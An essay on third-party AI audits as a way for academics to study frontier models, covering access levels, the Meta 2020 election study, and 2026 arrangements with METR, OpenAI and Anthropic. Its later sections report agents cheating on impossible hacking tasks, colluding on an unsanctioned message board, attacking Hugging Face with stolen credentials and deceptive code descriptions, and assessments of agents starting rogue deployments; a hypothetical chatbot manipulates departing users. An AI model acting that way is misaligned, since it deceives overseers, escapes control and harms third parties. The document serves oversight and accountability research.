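# Third-Party AI Auditors as a Link Between Developers and Academic Researchers, and the Access and Expertise They Need

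## What is a third-party AI audit, and why might academics need one to reach industry models?

In a third-party AI audit, a person or organisation independent of both an AI company and its customers examines the company's models or practices. The auditor compares the findings with a standard, or with the company's own claims, and reports a judgement. Accountants have long checked company accounts in a similar way, and laboratories have long tested consumer products, but the practice is new in AI. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep many details of those models private, partly to protect their business and partly because some details would help criminals.

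That secrecy also prevents university researchers from studying the models. Many of them are experts in fields where the models' behaviour matters, such as medicine or elections. An auditor with access might let them do so without joining the teams that build the models.

### Who audits whom

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification of audits, which depends on how the auditor is related to the company. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product, as an in-house AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that the product meets the terms of a contract. For example, a city buying facial recognition software might test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the product, typically against an existing standard. The US Food and Drug Administration does this when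 it audits a medical AI tool before it is sold. Another of the paper's examples is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

Not everyone would count the Facebook example as a third-party audit, because Facebook engaged the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any contractor of the developer as a second party and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and nonprofits that the company did not hire. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second-party" to a different team inside the same company. For frontier models, the broader usage, which counts hired outsiders as third parties, seems more practical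 because developers rarely show anyone private information without a contract. But it leaves open whether an auditor with a contract is independent in fact.

The case for using auditors from outside the company rests on conflicts of interest. Raji and colleagues cite Google as an example. By their account, it dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became central to its product plans.

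### Audits, evaluations, red teams and research

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For example, if a developer states that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, an auditor would want to see the test records, talk to the staff who ran the tests, and probably rerun some of the tests.

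An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model can do or tends to do, and an audit may use it as one piece of evidence. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues found in these evaluations.

In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to make a system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into writing malware. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes red teaming as an auditing tool that a company's internal audit department could use to check whether the risk managers had missed anything. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove much, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

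In ordinary research, unlike all of these, the researcher picks the question and may have no dealings with the company. Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis software, is the standard example. Until outsiders did this work, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups, so they did not show that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues note that by convention such work does not count as auditing, however much it exposes. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), by contrast, lists researchers among external auditors. Access matters more than the label, because an auditor can often ask for private records that a researcher usually cannot request.

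### What there is to see inside a model

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them that the developer saves at one point during training. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input, change with each input. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as it works toward an answer. It is easier to read than weights or activations because it is text, and it can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer does not show.

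Auditors describe their access by how much of this they can reach. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain copies of it. Contextual information consists of facts that lie outside the model, such as its training data, its code, the company's internal test results and its incident records. (Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, so the boundaries vary a little between authors.)

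If a model wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe together, an auditor with black-box access can see the answer and rephrase the question. With grey-box access, the auditor might find that the model gave "safe" only slightly more probability than "unsafe". With white-box access, the auditor could search for the internal activity behind the error. Only contextual information would show whether users had already reported the mistake and what the company did about it. Most third-party evaluations today have only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

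### What companies hold and universities lack

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. Academia produced one, and five came from collaborations between the two. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. The list is incomplete and favours models that set records or attract citations, but the gap between industry and academia is too wide for this selection to explain much of it.

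Companies also hold the records of what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists user logs, safety incident reports, the data that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. It compares 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six US universities. The companies' work increasingly concerned testing and adjusting models before release, and only the academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. High-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance and misinformation accounted for only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of data. That is plausible, but the low academic figure suggests that access alone would not change every researcher's interests.

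The best-known figures on academic computing come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small, the team recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. But *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier survey of language-technology researchers, also found shortages. In that survey, 62% of participants had fewer than eight GPUs, and 57.4% had been unable to run experiments for lack of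 computing.

The largest models with published sizes have about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Four of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that some respondents used can hold 320 gigabytes. A typical academic with four GPUs could not fit such a model on them even after compressing it to a quarter of its size, let alone retrain it. Permission to see a frontier model's weights would therefore be of little use without the computing power to work with them.

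Academics can still do careful experiments on small models. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, in 18 days, where the original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. But academics often cannot check whether their results hold for models hundreds of times larger.

Public money fills part of the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor. But the share of grant applications that the foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% over the 2025 fiscal year, and shared computing does not include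 access to proprietary models.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gave 70% for 2023 graduates. By 2024 the share had fallen to between 63% and 65%, depending on whether the count includes unemployed or self-employed graduates, according to Stanford HAI, which used the Taulbee Survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The share peaked at 77% in 2022. From 2022 to 2024, the number entering industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145.

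Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a "brain drain", but it may be too early to say so. The newest Taulbee figures, from the Computing Research Association (CRA), cover all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. In a fixed group of US departments, industry's share climbed from 54.8% in 2024 back to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. Universities are still hiring AI researchers, but industry hires about twice as many.

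Universities have expertise in nearly every subject on which people consult industry models, and they have no model of their own to sell. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and should instead judge quality, curate reliable knowledge and act as a counterweight to private interests. But they acknowledge that academics often lack the means to inspect or reproduce the systems they would be judging.

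### The auditor as a bridge

In its simplest form, the proposal divides the work between an auditor, who has the contract with the developer, the security clearance and the access, and an academic, who supplies methods and judgement. For example, a pharmacologist could write the questions about drug interactions, decide how to score the answers and specify which errors would endanger a patient. The auditor's staff would run the test on the developer's systems and report whatever results the contract lets them share. The pharmacologist would never handle the model's weights or work on the product.

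*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secured access to private information so that they could check developers' claims, and the embedded assessments of 2026 placed outside auditors inside developers. Brundage and colleagues add a legal arrangement that suits academics well. An auditing organisation that lacks some expertise can subcontract to specialists, and "flow-down" clauses bind those specialists to the lead auditor's duties, such as confidentiality. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the growth of auditing. Hatheway would go further by housing independent testing institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing and stable funding, which would make the academics auditors themselves.

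The main doubt about all such arrangements is that whoever grants access may shape the findings. The clearest precedent comes from social media, where Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with outside academics around the 2020 US election on experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company did not pay the outside researchers, and they had full independence throughout. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project from start to finish, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner also called the result "independence by permission" and did not consider the project a model for future collaborations. In a passage that the University of Wisconsin-Madison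 quotes, Wagner wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Both accounts can be true, since honest researchers can do sound work even when a company has narrowed the questions they study.

Needing a platform's permission can also bias results, even when no one interferes in a study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that platforms that let researchers download posts typically require them to delete any that the platform itself has removed. The rule protects privacy, but it also strips out much of the worst material, so studies that follow it will underestimate how much harmful content there was. Platforms can also end access, as Meta did when it shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) points out that even researchers who take no money from a platform depend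 on its willingness to give them access.

AI companies can control outside research in the same ways. Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits and require the company's approval to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A third-party auditor would still need the developer's permission, but academics would not have to ask for it themselves. An organisation that works with several developers may be harder to pressure than one professor with one dataset, but it may also have more to lose, since any auditor whose work depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR, which tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from the labs it works with,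 according to Hatheway.

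## How can academics contribute to a company's model without joining its development?

Academics can study a company's model in about six ways without joining the team that builds it. Greater access usually also gives the company more say over what they study and publish. The table's entries for the last two ways describe likely arrangements, because the terms depend on each contract.

| Route | Who sets the question | What the academic sees | Who pays | Who may publish | Does the work feed into training? |
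|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the public product | The academic | Outputs of released models | The academic, often from a grant | The academic | Only if the company acts on the findings or trains on the prompts |
| Company access programme | The academic, within topics the company favours | Released models, and occasionally usage data | The company | The academic, sometimes after company review | As above |
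| Expert testing for the developer | Mostly the developer | Sometimes unreleased models, or models without safeguards | The developer | The academic, with the developer's approval | It can inform safeguards and release decisions |
| Review of the developer's methods | The developer | Test designs, results and records | The developer | The academic, with the developer's approval | It changes the developer's tests more than the model |
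| Secondment to an audit organisation | The auditor and the academic, within an agreed scope | Whatever the auditor's contract allows | The auditor or the university | Both, on the contract's terms | Through the findings |
| University group as auditor | The group, within an agreed scope | Whatever its own contract allows | The developer, a government or a foundation | The group, on the contract's terms | Through the findings |

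### Released models and access programmes

Academics can test a released model, choosing the question and publishing the answer without the company's permission, but this has practical drawbacks. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers and drew on interviews with outside researchers. It found that thorough testing can be expensive and that developers may suspend the accounts of people who probe a model for weaknesses, often without an adequate appeal or safe harbour. Most of the developers also gave too little information about model versions for anyone to repeat a study reliably.

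Access programmes help researchers pay to use a company's models but offer little other support. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend on any of its public models within 12 months. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme, also usually worth $1,000, for work on AI safety topics that the company considers high priority. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not explain its rejections. Both companies hold recipients to their ordinary usage policies, so researchers who get a model to misbehave as part of a study could lose their accounts.

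Access can also depend on personal contacts. Anthropic can exempt an outside researcher from its usage policy if the researcher already works closely with one of its employees, and it reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. Harrington and Vermeulen worried that developers who control access can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They recommended a programme with an independent intermediary, a role an auditor could play.

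In 2024 they also found that developers shared no information about how people used their models, but that has begun to change. In a call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered outside economists approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement, along with a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. The data never include conversations. The economists control the design and analysis, but they have to share interim findings and submit any publication to OpenAI for review. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Its fellows receive a stipend, computing and mentoring, but OpenAI gives them no access to its internal systems, so unlike the economists they cannot see private company data.

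### From award to use

Much of the free access that companies advertised in 2026 is for doing science with AI and does little for people who want to study the models themselves. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* starts with 10,000 researchers and will expand through 2027. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted seats. Researchers who are awarded access through such programs may still be unable to use it.

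Academics can receive access without having their university's permission to use it as intended, a problem the chemist Olga Lavinda calls the "authorization gap". In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda examined the public terms of ten access programmes, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, using two separate AI-assisted readings of each. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or achieved anything with it. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for universities to meet but found only three.

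In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the reading, the terms left some doubt about whether a recipient could start work without further action by the university. This is weak evidence of real obstacles, because the count includes cases that were merely unclear and the classification was the same in both readings for only five programmes.

Lavinda also describes trying to use an awarded 25-seat workspace for a research team. The university's policy required staff to contact its technology office before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda did so, received an automated ticket, and still had no substantive reply 18 days later. This is a single case reported by the applicant, and 18 days is not very long for a university. But it explains how a company could count 25 seats as awarded while nobody on the team had permission to use them. An academic who worked on an auditor's accounts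 and equipment might avoid this kind of review, though the university would probably still have to approve the outside work.

### Work that the developer commissions

To see more than a released model, academics usually have to work for the developer or for someone who has a contract with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three types of outside assessment. In independent evaluations, specialist organisations such as METR apply their own tests to early versions of a model. The other two types, expert probing and methodology review, require less equipment, so they suit individual academics better.

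In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel to try biology scenarios of their own on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The experts answered a question OpenAI had chosen, scoring how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI then included their answers in its assessment before release.

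In a methodology review, outside experts examine how a developer tests its models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It wanted to estimate what a criminal could achieve with the same technique. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to check its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, and recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

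Methodology review resembles the peer review academics already do, and it needs almost no computing power. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, notes that it cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. A reviewer who sees only documents also has to trust that the company did what they describe.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts it has released, confidential information includes the output of any model version that is not public when the assessor wants to publish. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That delay might be acceptable to a tenured professor but probably not to a doctoral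 student who needs the results for a thesis.

### Working for an auditor, or becoming one

An academic on secondment keeps their university post while working temporarily for an audit organisation. They accept the limits on scope and publication that the auditor has agreed to, though they may have had no part in negotiating them.

A university group that acts as the auditor can negotiate its own terms and build up knowledge of a model over years. But it also has to pay for lawyers, keep confidential material secure and accept liability if something leaks. It may also have a conflict of interest that no single member can remove, for instance if another department depends on the developer being audited for grants or free computing.

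### The 2020 election study

Meta's 2020 election study of Facebook and Instagram is the main precedent for a university group working under contract with a technology company. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and, according to Meta, chose 15 more for their expertise. Outsiders could not have run the study's experiments alone, because only Meta controls its users' feeds.

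*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers cut the content that some users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and, after up to three months, found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effects, including on polarisation and turnout.

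Allcott and colleagues set out how the two sides divided the work:

- **Design:** both sides designed the study, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, which they registered in advance.
- **Data:** Meta and NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. Meta wrote the code that processed the raw records, and the academics reviewed and approved it.
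- **Analysis and writing:** both sides analysed the data. The academics wrote the papers with comments from Meta, and the lead academics controlled the text and its publication.
- **Money:** Meta paid the research costs, such as participants' fees. The academics found money for assistants and teaching cover elsewhere.

Meta also had no right to block any result, according to Nyhan and colleagues. As written, these protections are strong, and better than the publication terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts.

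Michael Wagner, the project's observer, still had several reasons not to treat it as an example to follow. He had watched more than 500 hours of meetings, and he explained his reasons in "Independence by Permission", an article in *Science*, and in an interview with Tech Policy Press. One was that Meta funded the study. Another was that the academics never held the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often get that access by becoming temporary employees. These academics refused because they wanted no financial tie to Meta, so they had to rely on Meta's staff to handle the records. An outside auditor could in principle have access to the records without being on the company's payroll.

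The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

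Meta also influenced the agenda. It ruled out experiments that would have tested new Facebook features. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they expected those to show the smallest effects. The papers on these experiments were also the quickest to write, so the advice may have been innocent, but the first headlines were favourable to Meta.

The academics' control over analysis and text could not stop Meta from changing its feed during an experiment, which later led to a dispute. In another of the project's experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ordinary ranked feed with one in reverse chronological order, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But during those months Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed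 to limit misinformation about voter fraud, which the paper did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. The ranked feed in the experiment therefore probably contained less untrustworthy content than the one people normally saw.

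The drop covers roughly the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes caused all of it and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32% instead of 41%, so the original finding would be weaker but would still hold. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the drop.

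The original team stood by its conclusions and said its paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said that it had been forthcoming. Either way, the academics needed a log of what the company changed and when. Academics who test an AI model need one too, because a developer can alter the model, its filters or its hidden instructions halfway through a study. A good contract would require the developer to keep the tested version unchanged or record every change.

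It also helped that people outside the partnership could check it. Bagchi and colleagues had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company had no part in their study and did not review it. When they wrote, Meta had not updated the shared dataset since 2022. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* argues that this dependence on a company for data is unusual, since academics studying other industries can often generate their own. AI is somewhere in between, since anyone can at least put questions to a public chatbot.

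### A hypothetical secondment

Suppose an auditor has a contract to assess a developer's next chatbot before release, and a psychologist who studies manipulation joins the auditor's team for eight weeks. The university keeps paying the psychologist's salary, and the auditor reimburses the university. The psychologist signs the same confidentiality terms as the auditor's staff, but keeps the rights to any test materials and agrees not to work for the developer for a year afterwards.

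The psychologist wants to find out whether the chatbot manipulates people who try to end a conversation. Before seeing the model, the psychologist writes down what counts as manipulation, such as making users feel guilty or inventing a reason to stay, and how raters should score it. In the first two weeks, the psychologist reads the developer's test records and finds that they cover only sales pitches. The psychologist then writes 400 scenarios in which a user says goodbye.

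Over the next three weeks, the auditor's engineers run the scenarios on the new model and on the current public one. Raters score the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and find manipulation in 36 of the new model's 400 replies (9%) and in 8 of the current model's (2%). In week six, the psychologist reads the new model's chain of thought for those 36 replies, looking for signs that the model was trying to prolong the conversation.

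In week seven, the auditor gives the developer the overall result and 200 of the 400 scenarios, and keeps the rest secret. The developer retrains the model. In the last week, the auditor runs the secret scenarios again, and the number of manipulative replies to them falls from 18 to 4. If the developer had received all 400, it could have trained the model on those exact cases, and a better score would have been weak evidence that the model had improved more generally.

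The psychologist now wants to publish. Under terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts, the results from the early version would stay confidential even after the launch, because that version never became public. So the psychologist waits for the launch, runs the scenarios on the released model from a university account, and writes the paper mainly about those results. The auditor and the developer receive a draft. The contract gives the developer 30 days to point out errors and remove secrets, but no right to change the conclusions. The published paper names the model version and the funding source, and states that the developer reviewed the draft.

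### Where auditing becomes consulting

The psychologist in this example improved the chatbot, so "without joining development" cannot mean having no effect on the product. Even a paper about a public model can lead the company to fix the model. An academic who refuses to improve a company's product at all would have to avoid publishing anything useful about its faults.

A more workable test is whether the academic makes choices that an auditor will later have to judge. Suppose the developer asks the psychologist how the chatbot should say goodbye instead. Explaining why a reply is manipulative is part of the audit. Writing several hundred good farewells for the developer to train on is development, and a psychologist who did that could no longer assess the result impartially. Advice on what kind of fix to try falls between the two, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

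Some work called third-party assessment is already close to consulting. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one of the three main functions of such assessment, alongside confirming the developer's results and testing its claims by different methods. In supplementation, outsiders design special tests for the developer or provide extra staff during busy periods. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims. The work can be valuable, but the public should not treat it as an independent judgement.

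Methodology reviews raise a milder version of the problem. The gpt-oss reviewers improved OpenAI's procedure, so if they assessed it a year later, they would partly be judging their own suggestions. OpenAI's public record of which suggestions it adopted helps, because readers can work out which parts of the procedure came from the reviewers.

Financial auditing shows one way to keep the two roles apart. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from keeping the books or designing the financial information systems of public companies they audit. A similar rule for AI could bar anyone who wrote training data, designed safeguards or set release criteria for a model from auditing that part of it for a fixed period. Auditors could also give all their advice in writing and list it in the published report, keep some test cases secret, as in the example, and have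 a different person check the fix.

A strict ban on everyone who has ever advised a developer would probably exclude many of the best experts, and there are few qualified people to begin with. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A narrower ban, tied to the particular system and limited in time, seems more sensible. It would let the psychologist who wrote the farewells audit another developer's chatbot the following month.

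## What have companies let outside auditors see so far?

An academic who works through an auditor can see no more than the developer shows the auditor. For several years, developers mainly gave auditors a model to test around the time of its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the nonprofit's assessments going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and most of them concern a single model. Four arrangements in 2026, all involving METR, went further by giving outsiders unreleased models, internal records and, to varying degrees, time with staff.

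### A month at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission.

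Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

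METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change within months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The assessment covered each company from 16 February to 16 March, instead of examining one model before its launch. This suits the risk in question because a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it, so a test tied to the launch could come too late or not happen.

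The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements that required METR to submit its reports for review and approval. But METR acknowledges that the companies still had other kinds of influence. They could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

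Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would have seen the same report on the other four. A process like this therefore provides better evidence about the companies that stay than about the industry as a whole. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

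### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked outsiders to study what the agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked on a contract with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

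On 29 July, the day the first visit began, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

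OpenAI added the last question, and the answer was partly yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company released a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before its release.

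The investigators also could not query the internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the agents had already written. Nobody could put one of these agents back in the same situation, change a detail and see whether it behaved differently.

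The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they could read only what the company gave them. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and a second one, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that used the message board without attacking anything. After the investigators noted this gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit with 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for the board's address.

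To check whether this larger set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Auditors can use this kind of check whenever a company selects the records, provided they have a second source to compare them with, as the message board was here.

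The three investigators could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million English words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators spot-checked what they could.

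Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made errors a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description.

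Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to interpret the evidence, had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it had deceived them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a different developer's model for part of the reading might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let another company's system process its confidential records.

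OpenAI let the team describe the general scope and terms of the work but could redact any other private information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in public, so the team paraphrased others. The team states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their editing decisions.

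The report is unusually informative despite the restrictive terms. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and the company gave them more data when they asked. The findings about how the agents behaved seem well supported, but they don't show whether OpenAI had been careless.

### Anthropic's pledge and the first embedded team

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive,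 Sam Altman, promised similar access.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training and talk directly to staff. It added that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

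In a public letter that day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions rule out organisations that have other significant business with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

METR, not Faculty, was the first to receive the promised access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a six-member METR team. The team works on company computers in Anthropic's offices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement at length, reports that the team's internal tools are on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with the team as they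 would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Anthropic still withholds three kinds of information: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models, meaning the design of their neural networks. It worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

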